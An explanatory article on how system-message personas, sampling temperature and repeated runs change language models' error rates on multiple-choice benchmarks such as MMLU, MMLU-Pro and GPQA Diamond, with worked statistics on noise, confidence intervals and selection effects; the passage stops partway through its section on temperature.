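# How personas, sampling temperature and repeated runs change a language model's error rate on multiple-choice tests, and how many runs are needed

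## What a multiple-choice error rate measures, and what a run is

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Researchers and developers often measure these models with multiple-choice tests like those that schools and licensing boards give to people. Each question has a few lettered options, and an answer key lists the correct one. The error rate is the share of questions that the scoring program marks wrong. It equals one minus the accuracy, so a model with 85% accuracy has an error rate of 15%.

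A model can get different scores on the same test because most ways of producing an answer involve random draws. Its score may also change if the evaluator adds a persona to the instructions ("You are a lawyer") or changes the temperature, the number that controls how widely the random draws spread. To tell the effect of such a change from luck, the evaluator needs repeated measurements, some statistics, and an understanding of how answers are produced and scored.

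### Three tests

MMLU is the oldest of the three tests most relevant here. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced its 15,908 questions, which cover 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many are practice questions for exams such as the US medical licensing exam. About 14,000 of the questions form the test set. Each has four options, so blind guessing gets 25% right. The test uses multiple choice because a letter is easier to grade than free text.

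Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro*, a harder successor to MMLU, after the leading models' scores had bunched together near the top of the original test. They ran eight fairly small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right. Then they added questions from science and mathematics sources and had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options per question. Human reviewers removed added options that turned out to be correct, which leaves 83% of the questions with ten options and an average of 9.47. Guessing therefore gets slightly more than 10% of the questions right.

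GPQA Diamond is far smaller, with 198 questions. They come from GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry written so that a web search is of little help. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), Diamond keeps the questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-expert validators got wrong. The top accuracy on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard was 95.45% on 1 September 2026, equivalent to nine wrong answers.

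| Test | Questions | Options | Error rate from guessing | Weight of one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (test set) | about 14,000 | 4 | 75% | 0.007 percentage points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to 10 | just under 90% | 0.008 percentage points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 75% | 0.5 percentage points |

### From a question to a score

In one GPQA Diamond question, the test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let an observer tell apart two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy. For the shorter of these lifetimes the uncertainty is roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts (eV), so only the largest option, 10⁻⁴ eV, is enough.

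To put this to a model, evaluation software first assembles the input. *Solvers*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), documents the steps for Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation framework. The input starts with the system message, which is instruction text that precedes the user's question. An evaluator can leave it empty, use a generic line ("You are a helpful assistant.") or assign a persona; one example in UK AISI's documentation begins "You are a computer security expert". The user prompt follows, with the question, the lettered options and an instruction about the form of the reply. In Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a ready-made version of the test for Inspect, that instruction is to give the word "ANSWER" and a letter.

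Even the correct letter depends on the set-up, since software can shuffle the options and adjust the key to match. Inspect Evals lists 10⁻⁴ eV as the first option in the quantum question, while *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) lists it as option D.

The model then generates its reply in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The software divides these scores by the temperature, converts the results into probabilities and draws one token according to them. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. If the reply is only a letter, one or a few draws determine the answer. If the model first writes out its reasoning, the letter may come after hundreds or thousands of draws. Each draw affects all the later ones, so a single different word early on can change the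 reasoning that follows and lead to a different letter.

A scoring program then finds that letter, usually by searching for a fixed text pattern. Wang and colleagues' program searches for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then tries a second pattern, and picks an option at random if both fail. Other evaluators count such a reply as wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, gives no points for a GPQA Diamond reply that lacks the required form, so a model that formats its answers badly can score below the guessing rate. If the program finds a letter, it compares it with the key and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

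An answer marked wrong is therefore not always an error in physics. The model may have reasoned correctly and made a mistake in the last line, or the answer key may be wrong. In the expert review for MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues counted 350 incorrect answers in the material from MMLU.

Not everyone who reports a GPQA Diamond score follows the same procedure. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the default settings of four code libraries that run the test. The prompt wording is different in each. Two libraries set no system message, and the default temperature is 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1 in the other.

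### Scoring without random draws

An evaluator can also score a model without having it generate an answer. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues ended every prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable letter counted as the model's answer. This involves no sampling, so a chance draw cannot change the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a variant that uses the probability of the correct letter, between 0 and 1, as the score.

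The two rules can give quite different scores. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.35, C 0.15 and D 0.10, and the correct option is B. The question scores 0 every time under the rule of Hendrycks and colleagues and 0.35 every time under Miller's. If the model instead draws its letter from these probabilities, it scores 1 in 35% of attempts and 0 in the rest, which also averages 0.35. Miller's rule therefore gives the average result of sampling without the random variation between attempts. The most-probable-letter rule gives the result of greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token.

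Both rules work only when the provider discloses token probabilities and the answer is the first thing the model writes. If the model reasons before giving a letter, the letter's probability depends on that reasoning, which is randomly sampled. For models that reason in writing, evaluators therefore have to generate replies and extract the letters.

### Runs, seeds and success probabilities

A run is one complete pass of a model through all questions of a test under fixed settings. The settings include the model version, the system message, the wording of the prompt, the temperature, the limit on reply length and the extraction rule. Terms vary between sources. Inspect Evals calls a run an "epoch" and does four by default on GPQA Diamond. Meincke and colleagues put each of the 198 questions to a model 100 times per prompt and count this as 19,800 runs, which is 100 runs as defined here. The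 International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, calls one attempt at one question a "trial" and a whole set of evaluations a "testing run" in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

Computers make random draws using a sequence of random-looking numbers generated from a starting number, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence and so, in principle, the same replies, though in practice replies can differ even at temperature zero, where there should be no random draw. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but it does not bring the score closer to the model's average, because it only preserves one arbitrary outcome. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, also calls fixing the seed brittle, because it works only on exactly the same model.

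Each question *i* has a success probability *p_i*, the chance that the model answers it correctly under fixed settings. An evaluator can't observe *p_i* directly, but can estimate it by asking the question many times and averaging the recorded 1s and 0s. The expected error rate on a test is one minus the average of the *p_i*. Here are three runs of one model on an invented test of five questions.

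| Question | *p_i* | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | right | right | right |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | right | right |
| 3 | 0.6 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | 0.3 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 5 | 0.0 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Error rate** | 44% expected | 40% | 60% | 40% |

All runs use the same model and settings. Only the result on question 3 changed from run 1 to run 2, which raised the error rate by 20 percentage points. Runs 1 and 3 have the same error rate, although their results differ on two questions. With these probabilities, half of all runs have an error rate of 40%, another 31% of runs have 60%, and the rest have 20% or, rarely, 80%. Two runs picked at random have different error rates about 63% of the time. Questions 1 and 5 don't add to this variation because the model always gets question 1 right and question 5 wrong.

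The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. A single run of this tiny test estimates the expected 44% with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The standard error is smaller on a longer test with a similar mix of questions, because lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel.

An evaluator can compute a 95% confidence interval from the standard error. In Miller's formula, the interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, so an error rate of 30% with a standard error of 3 points has an interval from 24.1% to 35.9%. If many evaluators repeated the whole measurement and each computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. The formula relies on the bell-shaped distribution that averages over many questions tend to follow, so it doesn't work for a test of five questions.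 Some published charts use narrower intervals for their error bars. Epoch AI draws its bars one standard error to each side, which corresponds to a confidence interval of about 68%.

### A shift in the score and chance variation

Suppose the evaluator adds a persona to the system message of the five-question test, and this raises the success probability on question 4 from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers the one on question 3 from 0.6 to 0.5. The expected error rate falls from 44% to 40%. This is a shift, because the persona has changed the *p_i* themselves. Averaging over more runs reduces chance variation, which doesn't change the *p_i*, but it doesn't remove the 4-point difference.

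The two are easy to confuse in a single run. This persona helps on average, but if an evaluator did one run with it and one without, the persona run would be worse a quarter of the time, and the runs would tie more than a third of the time. A persona can also change the model's behaviour without changing the expected error rate, for example by adding 0.2 to the probability of success on one question and subtracting 0.2 on another.

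Temperature can also shift the expected score, because it affects the success probabilities. Evaluators may be tempted to lower it to reduce noise, since this usually makes replies more uniform. Wang finds that averaging over repeated answers and fixing the seed are the only common remedies for noisy scores that leave the mean unchanged. Lower temperatures and majority votes among several answers do not preserve it.

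### These questions, or questions like them

An error rate can estimate two different quantities. The fixed-test error rate is the model's expected error rate on exactly the questions in the test. The population error rate is its expected error rate on all questions of the kind that the test samples. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls the corresponding accuracies "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". An evaluator has to choose between them because each requires its own calculation of uncertainty, as NIST's *New Report* announcing the work explains.

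Sometimes only the fixed questions matter, as in Wang's example of a driving test with a published list of questions. But someone who cites a GPQA Diamond score as evidence that a model is good at physics is making a claim about a larger population of questions. Miller's formulas therefore treat a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. GPQA Diamond questions were chosen partly because non-experts got them wrong, and MMLU-Pro includes an MMLU question only if at least four of eight older models got it wrong. A population error rate from either test therefore describes questions that would pass the same filter, which are harder than physics or law questions in general.

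## How a persona in the system message changes the error rate

A persona comes before everything else in the input, so even a single sentence such as "You are a lawyer" has some effect on every token of the reply, including the answer letter for a chemistry question. The effect on the score is usually small. The two broadest studies of right-or-wrong questions found average changes close to zero, although some small models gain or lose ten percentage points or more.

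### How one sentence can alter a score

A persona can directly change the relative probabilities of the answer options. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by giving a model the same question with two personas that differ in one attribute. It reports the change in log odds, the logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's. The paper's questions concern opinions and judgments, but the arithmetic also applies to test questions. Suppose only two options have a substantial probability, and a persona adds 0.5 to the log odds of the correct one. This multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. A success probability of 0.50 then rises to 0.62, while one of 0.95 rises only to 0.97. Most of the change in a score therefore comes from questions on which the two options have similar probabilities. Under greedy decoding,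 an answer changes only if the shift makes a different option the most probable.

Personas also change how much the model writes before it answers. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash hard science questions under several system messages. Replies averaged 1,360 tokens with the message "You are a helpful assistant." A one-sentence professional role raised the average by 14%, and a long description of the profession raised it by 76%. Extra reasoning can help the model catch a mistake, but the model can also reach the reply limit before it gives a letter.

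A limit on reply length badly distorted one result in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural knowledge. The test allowed OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B 300 tokens per multiple-choice question, including its hidden reasoning. About 60% of its replies came back empty, and the scoring program marked them wrong. Accuracy was 45.9% without a persona and 37.4% with one, but when the model did answer, it was right 97% of the time. The 8.5-point drop may therefore mostly reflect longer reasoning that used up the limit.

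Refusals also lose points, because a reply that declines to answer contains no letter. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Refusals should matter less on an ordinary science test. Kassis counted replies without a readable answer, which would include refusals. These made up at most 0.1% of replies under any system message on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, and between 1.8% and 2.3% on the multiple-choice science questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test.

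Some personas are also meant to produce mistakes. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) contains prompts that instruct a model to pretend to be an 11-year-old pupil with a maths problem, and one version includes an instruction to give a plausible wrong answer if the pupil would struggle. Models are not very good at this. In *Novice Learner and Expert Tutor* (2023), GPT-4 chose the wrong option that fitted a described misconception 61.7% of the time. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also reports that models have difficulty suppressing knowledge that a less knowledgeable persona would lack. The error rate under such a persona therefore depends on the model's ability to imitate the persona as well as its own knowledge.

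### 162 roles on MMLU questions

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023, later extended to models from 2024) was the first large study of personas on factual questions. It used 2,410 questions from 26 MMLU subjects and 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. Each role appeared in four prompts. One assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer"), one assigned it to the person the model was addressing ("You are talking to a fireman"), and the other two were versions of these that began with "Imagine". The control was the question with no role. The study tested nine open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and asked each about 1.6 million questions.

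The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted accuracy from the persona, with a separate baseline for each model. No persona did significantly better than the control. On any given model, most personas had no significant effect, and some lowered accuracy, such as "ecologist" with Mistral-7B. More personas lowered accuracy in Llama-3-70B than in the smaller Llama, but this effect of size was not general, since none of the 162 personas had a significant effect on either the 7-billion or the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

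Guides to prompt writing often recommend a role that matches the subject. Zheng and colleagues found that matching roles scored 0.4 percentage points higher than non-matching ones, or about ten of the 2,410 questions. This tiny difference is statistically significant because the study contains so many answers. The comparison is between roles, so it doesn't show that a lawyer persona beats no persona on law questions. Prompts that described the listener did slightly better than prompts that described the model, and gender-neutral roles did slightly better than gendered ones.

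The team also looked for properties of a role that would explain its score. The frequency of the role's name in books correlated only weakly with accuracy, and the strongest coefficient was −0.23. Similarity in meaning between the prompt and the question correlated more strongly with accuracy on one model (0.39) but hardly at all on another.

These results don't rule out a gain of a few tenths of a point, which a study of this size could miss for any single role.

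### Long professional profiles on a recent model

All the models in that study are now at least two years old. In September 2026, Kassis tested a recent model with much longer personas. They came from a library of 503 profiles that his employer, K-Dense, publishes. Each profile describes how a scientist or engineer in one profession works, including the profession's tools, common errors and reporting standards, and the median profile has about 2,500 words. The result is unfavourable to the profiles, so bias in their favour is unlikely to explain it, but the raw logs are not public.

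He compared five system messages on nine sets of science questions, keeping the user prompt the same throughout. Most of the questions are multiple choice, but some ask for a number, a missing word or the correct order of steps in a laboratory protocol. One control was a profile of similar length from an unrelated field. For example, a haematology question might come with the profile of a scientist in regenerative medicine. Another control was a general guide to scientific rigour that named no field. After retries, 4,488 of the 4,531 questions had a valid reply under all five messages.

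| System message | Mean error rate, nine sets | Error rate, SuperGPQA | Tokens per reply, SuperGPQA | Calls that failed at first, SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 27.3% | 28.6% | 1,360 | 27.9% |
| One-sentence role | 27.5% | 28.3% | 1,547 | 14.3% |
| General guide to rigour | 27.0% | 27.3% | 2,403 | 1.2% |
| Profile from another field | 27.6% | 27.8% | 2,219 | 0.7% |
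| Matching profile | 27.9% | 27.8% | 2,390 | 1.2% |

Average accuracy was 0.6 points lower with the matching profile than with the helpful-assistant line, and the 95% interval for this difference runs from −1.5 to +0.2. Kassis made 36 comparisons between the matching profile and the other messages, one for each control on each question set. The interval excluded zero in four of them, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. A successful reply with the profile cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as one with the short message.

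The differences in the last column of the table come from technical failures at the provider, not from the model's knowledge. Calls with the short helpful-assistant line failed far more often, for reasons that Kassis could not identify. If he had counted failed calls as wrong answers instead of retrying them, the error rate on SuperGPQA would have been 46.0% with that line and 28.4% with the matching profile. A careless evaluator could have reported this as a 17.6-point gain from expertise, even though the profile from an unrelated field would have produced nearly the same gain.

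Kassis also repeated part of the test three times, using 280 SuperGPQA questions that had valid replies in every run. Accuracy with the matching profile was higher than with the helpful-assistant line by 1.8 points in the first run, 0.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third. Accuracy with the helpful-assistant line varied by 2.1 points between its best and worst runs.

Chance can explain differences of this size. Between two runs with the helpful-assistant line, an average of 7.4% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the model answers question *i* correctly with probability *p_i*, the chance of such a change is 2*p_i*(1 − *p_i*). Half the observed rate, 0.037, therefore estimates the answer noise, which is the average of *p_i*(1 − *p_i*) over the questions. The standard error is then √(0.037/280), or 1.15 points, for one run on 280 questions and about 1.6 points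 for the difference between two single runs. The gain after the first run alone was only slightly larger than one standard error.

A long persona can raise the error rate more when the model has a fixed token budget. In a separate test, Kassis had the model solve 60 bioinformatics problems with software tools, three times with the bioinformatician profile and three times with the short message. It solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% with the short message. The software resent the profile at every step, which used up the token allowance. With the profile, 88 of 180 attempts hit a token or time limit, compared with 61 of 180 with the short message. These problems were not multiple-choice, but the same could happen on any test that limits total tokens.

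### Evidence for gains

Earlier work was more favourable to expert roles. According to Kassis's summary, Salewski and colleagues (2023) found that personas from the relevant domain outperform personas from other domains, and Xu and colleagues (2023) improved answers by giving the model a detailed description of an expert suited to each question. Such descriptions can be very specific. For a question about what elephants think of humans, *Principled Personas* (2025) gives experts in biology, zoology and elephants as examples.

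These findings are compatible with finding no effect on multiple-choice tests. Salewski and colleagues compared roles with each other, as Zheng and colleagues did when they found a difference of 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues had a model judge the quality of the answers, and a judge may reward qualities that an answer key doesn't measure. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found only small overall differences. The roles made answers seem more expert and better structured, which doesn't raise a multiple-choice score, but also less readable and less direct.

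Uzor and colleagues report the clearest gain on multiple-choice questions, and the personas' expertise did not cause it. They wrote 296 questions on the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria and asked each with three combinations of English and Igbo, for a total of 888 items. The ten personas combined five roles, including a teenage boy, a widowed woman and a professor, with two Nigerian states. They ran every model at temperature zero.

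| Model | Accuracy without persona | Average with ten personas | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 70.2% | +10.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 93.3% | +1.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.6% | 89.9% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 71.6% | 71.8% | +0.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.2% | 98.3% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.5% | 78.6% | −2.9 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 93.2% | 87.7% | −5.5 |

The table omits GPT-OSS 20B because of its empty replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, every persona helped, by 8.1 to 12.8 points. The professor persona did best, but the widowed woman was less than five points behind. For AfriqueQwen, a model trained on African languages, every persona hurt. For both models, having a persona mattered much more than which persona it was. Uzor and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the Llama model to answer more carefully. Almost any extra sentence might equally have had this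 effect, and the two explanations are hard to separate without a neutral sentence of similar length as a control.

### Evidence for losses

Hu and colleagues report the largest losses. They tested 12 personas on small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In their main MMLU comparison, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal one such as "You are a mathematician." and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, but their experiments don't test this explanation directly. The error rates for individual models vary widely:

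| Model | Default system message | Empty system message | Average of 12 personas | Matching persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.3% | 28.7% | 33.1% | 31.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.2% | – | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6% | 36.0% | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 46.9% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 48.5% | 64.9% | 65.6% |

Random sampling cannot explain these losses, because Hu and colleagues took the most probable option letter as the model's answer to each of the 14,042 MMLU test questions. But this scoring rule may have caused part of them. For social science questions, they used a general "helpful assistant" persona instead of a subject expert, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With the same persona, its accuracy on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%.

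The persona probably disturbed the probabilities of the answer letters, for example by making one letter the most likely on nearly every question. A model that had only lost access to some facts would not do worse than guessing. The same model might have answered many of these questions correctly if it could have written a full reply. This would also help explain why a one-sentence role lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by only 0.2 points on average in Kassis's test, where the model wrote out its reply, although Gemini is also a far stronger model.

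"No persona" can mean either an empty system message or the model's default one. In the table, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate was 4.4 points higher with an empty message than with its default. When an evaluator replaces the default message with a persona, part of any increase in errors may therefore come from removing the default.

Personas that describe a character or a social group can also lower accuracy. Hu and colleagues cite several negative findings, including work by Gupta and colleagues (2023) on implicit reasoning biases in models with assigned personas. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), instructions to adopt a personality lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, in all six conditions tested. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters fell from 82.3% to 78.6% with one personality and to 76.6% with another, while a Qwen model of the same size lost about two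 points with each. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, these two models' accuracy rose or fell by less than one point.

A description of the user can also change the error rate. *Who's Asking?* (2025) gave models such descriptions and found that accuracy usually fell when the person had no connection to the subject. In the worst case, on biomedical research questions, the models lost 55% of their original accuracy. When the description fitted the subject, accuracy on these questions rose for almost all models. To isolate the effect of the model's own persona, an evaluator therefore has to keep the description of the user constant.

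### Why the best of many personas looks better than it is

Someone who tries many personas and reports the best one will usually find an improvement, even if personas have no effect. Suppose that none of 162 personas changes accuracy and that each gets one run on 2,410 questions. With an answer noise of 0.05, the standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.05/2,410), or 0.46 points. The highest of 162 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The best persona should therefore score about 1.2 points above the average persona, which is 29 extra correct answers. The worst should score about as far below, so chance alone would produce a spread of about 2.4 points.

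If the evaluator then used an ordinary significance test to compare the winner with a single run without a persona, without correcting for the search, the winner would appear significantly better a little less than half the time.

The expected lead grows slowly with the number of personas and shrinks as the test gets longer. The table uses the same answer noise of 0.05 and one run per persona.

| Personas tried | Expected lead in standard errors | Lead on GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | Lead on 2,410 questions | Lead on MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions) |
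|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.8 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.4 points | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 50 | 2.2 | 3.6 points | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 162 | 2.7 | 4.2 points | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |

On a test as short as GPQA Diamond, trying ten personas once each is enough to produce an apparent gain of more than two points by luck. Averaging several runs per persona divides the lead from luck by the square root of the number of runs. With ten runs each, the 1.2-point lead from luck for 162 personas falls to about 0.4 points.

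If the personas do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the personas' true effects and *s* the standard error of each measurement. If the true effects and the measurement errors are both normally distributed, the real share of the lead averages *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²). If *τ* is 0.3 points and *s* is 0.46 points, about 30% of the lead would remain in a new measurement.

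The selection effect is much stronger when researchers choose the best role separately for each question. Zheng and colleagues found that this raises accuracy significantly, and they treat the result as the upper limit of what personas can achieve. But this procedure picks the role after looking at which answers were right. Suppose a model has only a 2% chance of getting a question right, whatever its role. With 162 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.98^162, or 96%. The procedure would then count the question as correct, and some role would appear ideal for it. This can happen even with greedy decoding, because small differences in wording can change the answer when the model gives two options similar probabilities. The upper limit is therefore very little evidence of the value of roles.

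A fair test requires choosing the role before seeing the answers. Zheng and colleagues also ran this kind of test, using 70% of the questions for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test. One method took the role that had done best on the training questions. Another used a small language model to identify each question's subject, with 78.1% accuracy, and then took the best training role for that subject. A third tried to predict the best role directly. Most methods did only marginally better than a role picked at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. We would expect this if the best roles on the training questions had mostly been lucky.

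An evaluator who still wants to use the best persona should measure it again after choosing it, because it may have scored best partly through lucky sampling. New runs on the same questions are enough to estimate the fixed-test error rate. Estimating the population error rate also requires new questions, because the persona's wording may happen to suit the ones used in the search.

Persona effects also need to be tested again on each new model. Zhou and colleagues used the pattern of persona effects in one model to predict the effects in another, across 42 pairings of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 40 of them, the borrowed pattern with one adjustable overall strength predicted worse than scaling all effects by the same factor. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful, even within the same model.

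## How sampling temperature changes the error rate

Temperature changes only how the software uses the model's token scores to pick tokens at random, whereas a persona changes the model's input. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 usually changes a multiple-choice score by a few percentage points or less. As the temperature rises above 1, models eventually produce text that contains no answer, and the error rate can reach 100%.

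### The softmax formula

The software uses the softmax function to convert token scores into probabilities. If *l_k* is the score of token *k*, which researchers call its logit, the probability of drawing that token is:

P(*k*) = e^(*l_k*/T) / Σ_i e^(*l_i*/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, so the most probable token becomes even more probable. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by zero, so software usually treats temperature zero as greedy decoding.

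Raising each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results gives the probabilities at temperature T. At T = 0.5 this means squaring the probabilities, and at T = 2 it means taking their square roots. Suppose a model answers with a single letter and gives options A to D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 at T = 1. The squares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.365, so option A has a probability of 0.25/0.365 = 0.685 at T = 0.5.

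| Option | Greedy (T = 0) | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.685 | 0.500 | 0.379 |
| B | 0 | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.294 |
| C | 0 | 0.062 | 0.150 | 0.208 |
| D | 0 | 0.007 | 0.050 | 0.120 |

Option A stays the most probable at every temperature, because dividing all scores by the same number cannot change their order.

### One-letter answers from a calibrated model

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to options match how often those options are correct. For example, 30% of the options to which it gives a probability of 0.30 are correct. If a calibrated model gives the four probabilities above on a large number of questions, option A is correct on half of them, B on 30%, C on 15% and D on 5%.

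Greedy decoding always answers A, which is right half the time, so its error rate is 50%. Sampling at T = 1 picks A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and each answer is right with the same probability as it is picked. The expected score is therefore the sum of the squares, 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365, which gives an error rate of 63.5%. The same calculation gives 57.4% at T = 0.5 and 68.5% at T = 2. No temperature above zero can do better than greedy decoding here, because each draw of B, C or D replaces an answer that is right more often.

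Sampling lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points when a model is confident than when it is unsure, but the relative increase in errors can be larger. If a calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.97 to one option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its error rate on such questions is 3% with greedy decoding and 5.9%, almost twice as high, with sampling at T = 1.

### Reasoning before the answer

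Greedy decoding can lose its advantage when the model writes out its reasoning first, because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the most probable answer.

Suppose that at T = 1 a model begins its solution to a physics question with an energy formula 40% of the time, a force diagram 30% of the time and a unit check 30% of the time. The energy formula always leads to a wrong option, and the other two always lead to the correct one. Sampling at T = 1 is therefore correct 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always starts with the energy formula and is always wrong. If the energy formula led to the correct option and the other two led to a wrong one, greedy decoding would always be correct and sampling at T = 1 would be correct 40% of the time.

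When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, greedy decoding may score higher or lower than sampling, even if the model's final answers are well calibrated. To find the model's most probable answer, an evaluator would have to sample many replies and count how often each answer letter appears.

### Some questions get easier and others harder

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature changes a model's chance of answering each question correctly. They typically drew 1,500 replies per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. They tested four open models on programming problems, mathematics problems and Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs.

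Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding gives the correct answer, the success probability starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises. If greedy decoding gives a wrong answer, the probability starts at 0, rises to a single peak and then falls. In the one-letter example, the probability of option A follows the first pattern and that of option B follows the second, peaking at about 0.30 near T = 1.2.

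On many questions with the second pattern, accuracy peaks at a temperature just above zero. Orly and colleagues describe these as fairly easy questions on which a little randomness is enough to steer the model away from a wrong greedy answer. Harder questions have a narrower range of suitable temperatures, though the range shrinks slowly as difficulty increases. The study focuses on the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The best temperature for that goal depends on the number of attempts and may differ from the best temperature for the ordinary error rate.

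As with personas, opposite changes on different questions can cancel out. For example, a model might get six of ten questions right under greedy decoding. If its success probability at T = 1 is 0.90 on each of those six and 0.15 on each of the other four, the expected number of correct answers is still 6 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.15 = 6. The error rate is 40% at both temperatures, although every success probability has changed. On a test where the model already gets almost everything right, it can improve on only a few questions, so a higher temperature is more likely to raise the error rate.

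### Average scores between 0 and 1

The best-known study of the average effect is Renze and Guven's *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024), though its models are now well out of date. They tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 questions from ten multiple-choice sets. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They also gave GPT-3.5 a 1,000-question version and compared five system prompts for it on the 100-question test, one of which assigned it the persona of an expert in the exam's subject.

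They found no significant effect of temperature for any of the nine models or five prompts. On the 1,000 questions, the p-value was 0.40. They recommended a temperature of zero because it makes results easier to reproduce and, in their view, does not reduce accuracy. The expert persona result shows no sign that personas and temperature interact, but it comes from one old model and 100 questions.

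Renze and Guven's statistical test was poorly suited to finding small effects. They used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares several independent groups of measurements by ranking them, but their groups were not independent because they used the same questions at every temperature. Most questions had scores near 0 or near 1, and the test treats these large differences between questions as noise.

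As a rough calculation, suppose the model's accuracy is 60%, its answer noise is 0.05, and it attempts each of 100 questions ten times at each of two temperatures. If an evaluator treats the questions as two unrelated samples, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 6.2 points. Comparing the temperatures question by question removes the variation between questions and lowers the standard error to about 1.0 point. The first method would miss most differences below about 12 points. With 1,000 questions, it would still miss most differences below about 4 points.

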